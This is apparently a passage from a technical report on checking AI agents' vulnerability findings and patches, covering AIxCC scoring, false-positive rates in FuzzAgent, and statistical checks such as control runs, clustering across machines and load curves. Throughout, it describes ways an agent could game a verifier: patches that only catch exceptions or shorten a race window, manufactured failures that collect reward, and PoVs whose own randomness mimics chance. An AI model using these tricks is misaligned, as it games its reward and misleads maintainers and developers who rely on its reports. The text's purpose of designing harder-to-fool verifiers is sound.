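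Team Atlanta, which won the final, reran the PoV after each patch but described a passing patch only as "likely correct". A patch can pass without fixing the bug, for example by wrapping the entry point of a Java program in code that catches every exception. Team Atlanta's accuracy across its submissions was 91%, compared with 44% for Theori, which relied on static analysis and produced three correct patches without any PoV. This suggests that rerunning PoVs is worthwhile, but the two systems differed in many other ways.

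The rules for the AIxCC final made it harder for a patch to succeed by hiding a failure. Patches had to pass functional tests and couldn't change the harness or the tests. Each patch was also scored against PoVs from every team and from the organisers, so a patch that blocked only one input would fail on others for the same bug.

A patch that only changes the timing can pass under all of these rules. Suppose a patch for the ksmbd race adds no lock but shortens the gap between thread A's lookup and its write to 1 microsecond, the time thread B needs between its two steps. On the quiet machine, B can no longer complete both steps within the gap, so the failure rate falls to zero and any number of runs will pass. If a busy machine then pauses A for 100 microseconds between its lookup and its write, the failure rate returns to 10%.

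To detect this, the verifier can force the named order on the patched version too. If the patch only shortened the gap, the server still crashes every time. With a proper lock, the order is impossible because thread B can't free the session while A is between its steps. The test then deadlocks, with A waiting for B to free the session and B waiting for A's lock. The test must detect this deadlock, or it will time out and record the correct fix as a failure.

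The main burden of these checks is build and test time. Team Atlanta reports that validating a single patch for the web server nginx took more than ten minutes. That wait is acceptable for a bounty report but may be too long for every attempt in training.

### How often explanations are wrong

In their work on FuzzAgent, Lyu and colleagues measured how often an AI system mistakes a harness error for a library bug. To judge a crash, FuzzAgent uses more than the stack trace. It reduces the harness to the part needed for the crash, reruns it in a debugger and reads the values of the relevant objects. It then looks for the rules those values should satisfy and decides whether the harness or the library broke them.

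FuzzAgent recorded 1,098 crashes in 20 libraries and reduced them to 128 suspected bugs. Human reviewers judged 102 of these to be genuine and 26 (20.31%) to be false positives. In 12 of the 26, FuzzAgent had missed a usage rule in the library's documentation. In eight, it had the relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion about the root cause. The other six were the reports that Lyu and colleagues withdrew after hearing from maintainers.

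Three earlier systems did much worse, with false-positive rates between 94% and 99.7%. PromeFuzz, which relies on stack traces and summaries, was wrong about 315 of the 316 bugs it reported. Lyu and colleagues attribute 93% of those errors to missing or badly chosen evidence, and only 21 errors to the model misreading sufficient evidence. Better access to the running program therefore seems to matter more than better reasoning about a stack trace.

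Newer models may reduce the remaining errors. FuzzAgent originally used DeepSeek V3.2. When Lyu and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 the 20 false positives from their own checks, it correctly classified 14 as harness errors. The replay included none of the real bugs, so it can't show whether GLM-5.2 would also reject more genuine bugs.

The three predictive tests would catch some of these mistakes. If an explanation names the wrong code, fixing that code shouldn't stop the crash. A missed usage rule is harder to detect. In the libaom example, where the harness allocates too little memory for one image format, a patch that makes the library reject that format would stop the crash. Functional tests should fail with this patch, because correct programs use the format too. The smallest fix that preserves the library's behaviour is in the harness, which is good evidence that the harness is at fault. But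 if the functional tests don't cover that format, the false claim could still pass.

All these figures concern library crashes found by fuzzing. The error rate for explanations of races could be higher, because a race depends on the order of several program states and a debugger shows only one. No comparable measurement for races seems to exist.

### Proof of understanding

DARPA once planned to require a "proof of understanding" with every PoV, as described in its *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Request for Comments (RFC)* (2023). Teams would have to name the harness, the sanitizer that should detect the bug, and the lines of code that contributed to it. A PoV could earn points only if the named sanitizer was the one that fired. DARPA intended to use the lines of code to check a team's understanding, but not for scoring.

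Trail of Bits, later a finalist, worried that the requirement could reject valid findings. Its post *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* points out that a single bug may fit three standard categories: out-of-bounds write, out-of-bounds read, and the broader out-of-bounds buffer operation. If each category had its own sanitizer and only one counted as correct, a team could find the bug and still lose the points. Trail of Bits recommended broader categories. Any test that compares an explanation with an answer key has this problem, which is a reason to test what the explanation predicts instead of its wording.

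By the semifinal in 2024, DARPA asked for the sanitizer and the commit (a recorded change to the source code) that had introduced the bug, and no longer asked for the lines of code. The organisers put at most one vulnerability in each commit, so the commit identified the bug without any argument about which lines mattered.

Naming the sanitizer proves very little, because a team that has triggered the crash has probably seen the sanitizer's report. Naming the commit is more informative because it connects the failure to a particular change, and a timeout on an overloaded machine has no such connection. This is true even though a team could find the commit by testing one version after another, without understanding the code.

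AIxCC dropped the requirement in its 2025 final. Teams could submit a structured report to demonstrate their understanding, but the organisers didn't score it. Teams could earn points for judging whether reports from the organisers were correct, which tested understanding separately from bug finding. The rules give no reason for the change. One possible reason is that the organisers defined each vulnerability only after the round, from the PoVs and patches, so they had no complete answer key to check explanations against.

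### Real bugs that nobody understands yet

Agents sometimes find a real bug but misidentify it. Agents trying to reproduce known vulnerabilities in CyberGym produced 759 PoVs that crashed the patched versions. Wang and colleagues ran these PoVs on the latest versions of the programs, and 35 still caused crashes. Manual analysis traced those crashes to nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, which had existed for an average of at least 969 days. The agents had been looking for other bugs, so a verifier that required a correct explanation at submission could have rejected all nine.

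Reports of races are especially likely to reach maintainers without a known root cause. Syzbot reports kernel crashes without explaining them, and developers sometimes have only a stack trace to work from. A submitter may also be unable to force the order of events that triggers the race when nobody has worked out what that order is. Rejecting such a report would deprive maintainers of useful evidence.

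The verifier can give provisional credit instead. It grants a small part of the reward when the failure recurs in a clean environment, and the rest when a root-cause claim passes the tests. The claim may come later or from someone else. If the maintainers repair the bug, for example, the verifier can use their patch for a before-and-after test. Until a claim passes, the verifier should list the finding as unexplained and keep it out of the count of confirmed bugs.

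Suppose the full reward is $1,000 and the provisional part is 10%. If manufactured failures pass the reruns 90% of the time, and 2% of those that pass also come with an explanation that passes the later tests, the expected reward for a manufactured failure falls from $900 to about $106. If a genuine race passes the reruns 62% of the time and the submitter can explain it 80% of the time, its expected reward falls only from $620 to about $508.

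This arrangement is reasonable for a bounty programme, where submitters also have costs and a reputation to protect. It works less well in training. If an honest search finds such a race in only 5% of attempts, it earns an average of about $25 per attempt, while manufacturing a failure still earns $106. The provisional part would have to be below 1% of the reward for honest searching to earn more.

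Developers should give an agent no training reward for an unexplained failure, even if they forward the failure to maintainers. The drawback is that the agent will learn to neglect races it can't explain. Developers could reduce this neglect by giving the agent a race detector and a controlled scheduler during the search, since both make it easier to turn a rare crash into a claim that the verifier can test.

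## Variance checks: control runs, clustering and response to load

The pattern of an unexplained failure across many runs can help narrow down its cause. A race in the target should cause failures only with the input that triggers it, whereas an overloaded machine should also cause them with a harmless input. A variance check tests such predictions statistically by comparing how failures vary across inputs, machines and times with how they would vary if the claimed bug were real.

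### Control runs

In a control run, the verifier keeps the conditions the same but removes the suspected cause, usually by replacing the PoV with a harmless input. For example, it might run each input 20 times on the same machine, under the same limits and load, with the 40 runs in random order. If all the PoV runs came first and another user's job ended halfway through, failures caused by that job could be wrongly attributed to the PoV.

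Suppose the suspect input fails in 8 of its 20 runs and the harmless one in none. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance would produce a split this uneven. Lecture notes from the University of Chicago explain the test with a woman who claims to taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. With eight cups, four of each kind, someone guessing has a 1 in 70 chance of picking the right four, because there are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose four cups.

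The verifier's calculation works the same way. If the input makes no difference, the eight failures are equally likely to fall on any 8 of the 40 runs. The probability that all eight fall on the suspect input is

C(20, 8) / C(40, 8) = 125,970 / 76,904,685 ≈ 0.0016.

This is a one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this favourable to the claim if the input makes no difference. The version of the test in the Python library SciPy calculates a two-sided value by default, which also counts splits in the opposite direction. The one-sided version suits a designer who wants to know only whether the PoV fails more often.

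Now suppose the harmless input fails seven times. If the choice of input made no difference, at least eight of the 15 failures would fall on the suspect input half the time, so the p-value is 0.5 and there is no evidence that the input matters. Without control runs, a 3-of-10 rule would have an 83% chance of accepting an input that fails 40% of the time.

After 20 control runs with no failures, the failure rate for harmless inputs could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. If that rate is b, all 20 runs pass with probability (1 − b)²⁰, which falls to 5% when b is about 14%. Fisher's test already accounts for this uncertainty, so the p-value of 0.0016 is still valid. But the verifier can't use the same 20 runs to conclude that the machine is reliable, because at a 14% failure rate a harmless input would meet a 3-of-10 rule 15% of the time. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would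 take 299 control runs with no failures.

### Choosing the harmless input

The control should resemble the PoV in everything except the suspected cause. A ten-byte file is a poor control for a large video, because a slow machine may delay only the video. For the ksmbd race, a good control sends the same requests over the same two connections but logs off only after the requests have finished. The verifier should choose the control, since an agent could pick one that is unusually unlikely to fail.

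Even a well-chosen control shows only that the input affects the failure rate. In the libaom example, I444 images cause a crash and I420 images don't, so Fisher's test would give overwhelming evidence of a difference even though the fault is in the harness. A PoV script that uses up the target's memory during its own runs would also fail more often than the control, so the verifier still needs to restrict what a PoV may do.

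### Running both inputs at once

Random order spreads changes in load evenly between the two inputs on average, but the changes still add noise. *Duet Benchmarking* (2020) describes a way to reduce this noise when comparing the speed of two programs on shared cloud machines. The two programs run at the same time, so interference affects both, and the analysis compares their measurements in pairs.

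A verifier can pair its runs in the same way. Suppose that in 20 pairs, both inputs fail in five, only the suspect input fails in seven, only the harmless one fails in one, and both pass in seven. The suspect input fails 12 times in total and the harmless one six times, for which Fisher's test gives a p-value of 5.5%. McNemar's test, a paired test, ignores the pairs with equal results. If the input made no difference, the single failure in each of the other eight pairs would be equally likely to come from either input, and at least seven would come from the suspect input only 3.5% of the time. The paired test gives stronger evidence here because it excludes the five pairs in which both inputs failed.

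The two runs must not disturb each other. If the PoV makes the target exhaust memory that both runs share, the control run fails too, which hides a real bug. Each run therefore needs its own memory limit and enough reserved memory to reach that limit, even though both runs share the machine's load.

### Failures across machines

The verifier can also check whether failures are spread over machines as chance would spread them. Suppose it runs a PoV ten times on each of ten identical machines and sees 30 failures. If every run fails independently with a probability of 30%, each machine should have three failures on average, with a variance of 10 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 2.1. Let xᵢ be the number of failures on machine i. The test statistic is

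χ² = Σ (xᵢ − 3)² / 2.1.

Suppose the machines have 1, 5, 3, 2, 4, 3, 5, 2, 1 and 4 failures. Their squared distances from the mean of three are 4, 4, 0, 1, 1, 0, 4, 1, 4 and 1. These add up to 20, so χ² is 20 / 2.1, or 9.5. With ten machines and one rate estimated from the data, the test has nine degrees of freedom, so χ² would average about nine by chance. It would be at least 9.5 by chance 39% of the time, so these failures look independent.

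| Failures on the ten machines | Sum of squared distances | χ² | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 3, 2, 4, 3, 5, 2, 1, 4 | 20 | 9.5 | As expected from chance |
| 10, 10, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 210 | 100 | Strong clustering |
| 3, 2, 4, 3, 3, 2, 4, 3, 3, 3 | 4 | 1.9 | Unusually even |

A value above 16.9 occurs by chance only 5% of the time. The second row, which has the pattern of the overloaded sessions described earlier, is far above that. A 3-of-10 rule applied only to the total for the ten machines gives the same result for the first two rows, because both have 30 failures in 100 runs.

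The third row deserves a closer look for the opposite reason, because its counts are more even than independent failures usually produce. A failure that occurs on a schedule, such as every third run, would produce counts like these. The schedule could be part of the submission, or it could have an innocent cause, such as a log file that fills up after three runs and is then emptied.

With only three expected failures per machine, the chi-square distribution is a rough approximation. It gives a probability of 0.7% for counts as even as those in the third row. Counting every way to distribute the 30 failures over the 100 runs gives the exact value, 1.3%. A verifier that regularly works with small counts can shuffle its recorded results among the machines a few thousand times and check how often the shuffled counts are as extreme as the observed ones.

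The same calculation works for sessions or hours instead of machines. The verifier should choose the groups in advance, because searching through many groupings will eventually turn up one that looks uneven.

### Environmental failures often come in clusters

Research on flaky tests supports the idea that a disturbed environment makes many things fail together. Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic Flakiness*, analysed 10,000 runs of the test suites of each of 24 Java projects, with a reboot after every run. They compared flaky tests by the runs in which they failed. If A and B are the sets of runs in which two tests failed, the Jaccard distance between them is

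J = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The distance between two tests is zero if they always failed together and one if they never did. Parry and colleagues grouped tests separated by small distances and found that 606 of 810 flaky tests (75%) fell into 45 clusters, averaging 13.5 tests each. In one project, two login tests failed in the same eight runs out of 10,000, each time because a server refused the connection.

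Manual inspection linked 25 of the 45 clusters to network problems and 14 to an external service or library. Only four involved timeouts. The 75% figure depends heavily on four projects, which supplied nearly four-fifths of the clustered tests, and 12 of the 22 projects with flaky tests had no clear cluster. SAP's developers have seen the same phenomenon on a smaller scale, with several linked tests in 127 of the 559 reports in *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System*.

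A verifier can check whether the environment is contributing to failures by running a test of an unrelated program alongside the PoV. Suppose that in 100 short time slots the PoV fails in 12, the unrelated test fails in 10, and both fail in 9. The Jaccard distance is 1 − 9/13, or 0.31. Independent failures would coincide in only about one slot, so something in the environment is probably affecting both. The second program has to be unrelated to the target, because a real defect in shared code could also make both tests fail together.

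Clustering in time also explains why immediate reruns can be misleading. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (Alshammari, Ammann and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which automatic reruns in Maven, a Java build tool, confirmed only 23% of flaky failures as flaky. The others kept failing, perhaps because the reruns took place under the same conditions as the original failure.

### Dismissing real failures as flaky

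A checker that learns what spurious failures usually look like may discard failures caused by real bugs. Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, tested this on nine months of results from the Chromium browser. They trained a model to recognise flaky tests from the words in the test code. When it labelled a failure as flaky, it was right 99.2% of the time, but it labelled 1,768 of 2,320 fault-triggering failures (76.2%) as flaky.

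The two figures are compatible because flaky failures were very common. The evaluation included 217,503 of them, so a model that called every failure flaky would have been right 98.9% of the time while missing every fault. Similarly, if a verifier receives mostly worthless reports and its designer measures only how many of the rejected reports were worthless, a rule that rejects everything scores well.

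Training the model on individual failures instead of tests reduced the share of faults it misclassified as flaky to 20.3%, but it produced many false alarms. The model correctly classified 91.3% of the flaky failures and labelled the remaining 18,900 or so as faults, compared with about 1,850 real faults. Haben and colleagues also found that more than a third of the faults came from tests that had been flaky at some other time. A submitter's or test's history of flaky failures is therefore a poor reason to ignore the next one.

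These results understate the difficulty for intermittent bugs. Chromium reruns a failed test up to five times and calls the failure flaky if any rerun passes. A real race condition that crashes half the time would almost always count as flaky in these data, and an outage that lasted through all the reruns would count as a fault.

Alshammari and colleagues compared the stack trace of each new failure with those of earlier ones. In some of the 22 projects they studied, this method never misclassified a real failure as flaky, but in others it was useless. They created the real failures by inserting small faults into the programs and kept only those that recurred in all 20 confirmation runs. The study therefore provides little evidence about real bugs that fail intermittently, which are the ones a verifier needs help with.

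Ignored test failures can reach users. Rahman and Rigby (2018), in *The impact of failing, flaky, and high failure tests*, found that Firefox builds that passed all their tests had a median of two crash reports, while builds with at least one failing test had a median of 508 in the beta version and 291 in the production version. Some of this gap may come from differences in how many people used each build, so it doesn't measure the harm from ignoring a test, but it is a good reason to send suspicious patterns to a person instead of rejecting them automatically.

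### Response to load

Control runs at one level of load can give a clear result that is easy to misread. For example, the program described earlier needs 30 milliseconds of processor time to answer a request and gives up after 200 milliseconds. Suppose one PoV needs the usual 30 milliseconds and another needs 60. The table shows how often each misses the deadline if the kernel grants the program its share of a processor in 100-millisecond periods.

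| Processors | Harmless request, 30 ms | PoV, 30 ms | PoV, 60 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A verifier that tested only at 0.2 processors would typically see the more demanding PoV fail in 8 of 20 runs and the harmless request in none, a difference for which Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.0016. The whole curve shows that this PoV fails in the same way as an ordinary request, but at a larger share of a processor. It makes the target do twice as much work, which may or may not exceed the declared budget. The other PoV has the same curve as the harmless request, so its failures are not evidence of a defect at any share of a processor.

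To obtain such curves, the verifier changes one resource at a time and runs both inputs at every level. Anthropic likewise varied a single resource on the coding benchmark SWE-bench, raising the available memory to as much as five times the baseline. Across 227 problems with ten samples each, the score rose by only 1.54 percentage points. A few levels are usually enough for a bug report. Of the 283 resource-affected tests that Silva and colleagues found, only 24 met their criterion in just one of the 15 restricted configurations.

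Load makes both real and spurious failures more frequent, so the PoV's failure rate under load is hard to interpret without the harmless input's rate. The harmless input never triggers the ksmbd race, even under heavy load, so the gap between the two rates widens as load increases. An ordinary deadline affects both inputs, so load raises both rates.

Leal, Silva and Teixeira (2026), in *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects*, provide real examples. They ran 137 tests that earlier research had found to be flaky, each 100 times normally and 100 times while the tool Shaker put the processor and memory under load. Three of the tests show how much the response can vary:

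| Test | Failures without load | Failures with load | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two web requests must appear in a proxy's record | 0 | 51 | The test may check before the proxy has recorded the second request |
| A timer must measure a one-second sleep to within 10 ms | 0 | 6 | The process wakes up late |
| An optimiser must find the minimum of a function | 5 | 11 | Its random starting points are sometimes unlucky |

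Load clearly affects the first test. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 1.4% for the second and about 10% for the third, so the difference in the third may be due to chance. Leal and colleagues call the first failure a genuine race, but whether it is a defect in the proxy library depends on what the library guarantees. If it doesn't guarantee that a request is recorded by the time the reply arrives, the test should have waited. The second test also responds to load, but only because it requires more precision than a busy machine can provide.

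Across all 137 tests, load made little difference, exposing 51 as flaky compared with 49 for the same number of ordinary runs. Randomness and network trouble were the most common causes where Leal and colleagues had that information. A failure rate that stays flat as load rises is therefore normal for many failures, but it counts against a submitter's claim that a crash depends on the timing of two threads.

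### Real bugs that differ between machines

Genuine bugs can also produce clustered failures, because their failure rates vary between machines. Suppose the verifier runs the ksmbd race 100 times on each of ten machines, five quiet and five busy, and each busy machine fails ten times while the quiet ones never fail. The average is five failures per machine, the variance is 100 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75, and χ² is 250 / 4.75, or about 53. Judged by the clustering test alone, this real bug would look almost as suspicious as a broken machine.

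Processors can also differ in ways unrelated to load. A processor's memory model determines the order in which one core's changes to memory become visible to other cores. *The Impact of Memory Models on Software Reliability in Multiprocessors* (2011) reports that the probability of a simple race between two threads causing an error depends on the memory model, although the differences between models become negligible as the number of threads grows. In *SoK: From Finding to Deployment* (2026), a study of how kernel bugs get fixed, 16.1% of the fixed bugs involved hardware dependence and 19.3% involved concurrency.

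Slower machines tend to have more failures of all kinds. Berndt and colleagues compared SAP's servers and found a correlation of 0.74 between a server's slowness and its rate of flaky failures. Like their figure for test length, this correlation comes from group averages, so it overstates how closely the two are related. Time limits probably weren't the main cause of the pattern, because every test had two hours to finish.

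A failure can also disappear altogether on another machine. When Leal and colleagues ran 137 tests on their own hardware, only 62 (45.3%) passed on some runs and failed on others, while 61 passed every time. They ran each test alone, whereas the original researchers had run whole test suites, so the hardware may not be the cause. The result is still relevant because a verifier also tends to change several things at once when it moves a PoV to its own environment.

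When failure counts differ between machines, the best response is to compare the PoV with the control on each machine separately. If the PoV fails ten times in 100 runs on a busy machine and the harmless control never does, the evidence from that machine is good, whatever happens on the quiet machines. The verifier can then combine the comparisons without confusing the effect of the input with the effect of the machine. If both inputs fail only on the same three machines, the verifier should examine those machines first.

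### Failures decided by a random draw

The optimiser test shows that all of these checks can miss failures caused by a test's own randomness. Its result depends on random numbers that it draws itself, so its failures are independent, occur at the same rate on every machine and hardly respond to load. A PoV that fails because of its own random draw would behave the same way. The harmless input would pass, the counts across machines would look like the first row of the chi-square table, and the load curve would be flat. A real bug that a randomly generated input sometimes triggers could produce the same results.

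Variance therefore isn't proof of a cause. A program can most easily imitate the pattern that looks most like chance, because a random draw produces it exactly.

The verifier can investigate such a PoV by fixing its random seed. If every run then gives the same result, the random draw decides the outcome, and the next step is to find out what the draw changes. If it selects the bytes that the PoV sends, the verifier can save the bytes from a failing run and submit them as an ordinary input. If they crash the target every time, the bug is stable and the PoV was unnecessarily random. If they never cause a failure, the draw was probably affecting something other than the target's input, such as the PoV script's own behaviour. This method requires the target's own randomness to stay fixed too, and it doesn't help if the result still varies with thread timing.

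### Several tests on one report

Each additional test makes a false alarm more likely. A verifier that compares two inputs at four levels of load and checks for clustering by machine and by hour runs six tests. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%. With ten tests, it is 40%.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With six tests, each p-value must be below 0.83%. The result of 8 failures against 0 is still significant, but the timer test's 6 against 0 in 100 runs no longer is.

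Bonferroni's correction becomes very strict when a verifier screens hundreds of reports together. Silva and colleagues instead used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those that pass. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th one with 5% × i/m. Every result up to the last one below its limit passes. With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.6, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three pass. Bonferroni's correction would accept only the first.

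The designer also has to decide how each test affects whether a report gets credit. If passing any one test earns credit, an agent has several chances to get lucky, but if failing any one means rejection, some honest reports will be rejected by chance. It makes more sense to choose one test in advance as the condition for credit, such as the control comparison at the declared load, and use the others to decide which reports a person should examine.

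A p-value also isn't the probability that a report is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports describe inputs that make the target fail more often, and a test at the 5% level detects 95% of them. About 48 of those 50 reports pass, but so do about 48 of the other 950, so half of the reports that pass are spurious. If an agent submits more worthless reports, this share rises without any change in the p-values of the existing reports.

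### The cost in runs

If the harmless input never fails, the PoV must fail at least five times to give a one-sided p-value below 5%. With 20 runs of each input, four PoV failures give 5.3% and five give 2.4%. The number of runs needed for a 95% chance of such a result depends mainly on the PoV's failure rate.

| Failure rate of the PoV | Failure rate of the harmless input | Runs of each input | Total |
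|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 28 | 56 |
| 10.4% (the ksmbd race on the busy machine) | 0% | 86 | 172 |
| 0.4% (the same race on the quiet machine) | 0% | about 2,290 | about 4,580 |
| 10% | 5% | over 600 | over 1,200 |

The last row shows how many extra runs a noisy environment requires. Reducing the baseline failure rate by fixing the machines or loosening tight limits saves far more runs than a better statistical test would.

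The verifier must also choose the number of runs in advance. If it keeps adding runs and stops as soon as the p-value drops below 5%, a harmless input will pass much more than 5% of the time. Sequential tests, which are designed for repeated checking, avoid this problem and can stop early when the evidence is clear.

A load curve with four levels and 86 runs of each of the two inputs per level requires 688 runs. These take about 11 minutes at one second per run, but four hours if the verifier spends 20 seconds restoring a clean environment before each run. The verifier can also use the suspect runs for the clustering test by spreading them over several machines. However, the chi-square approximation usually needs about five expected failures per machine, which means 1,250 runs on each machine for a race that fails in 0.4% of runs.

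This much checking is reasonable for a bounty report that might earn thousands of dollars. Training involves millions of attempts, so a developer could instead run a short control comparison on every submission that passes the reruns and apply the full set of checks only to a random sample. If harmless inputs fail as often as the reported ones in many of the sampled reports, the environment or the reward needs attention before training continues.
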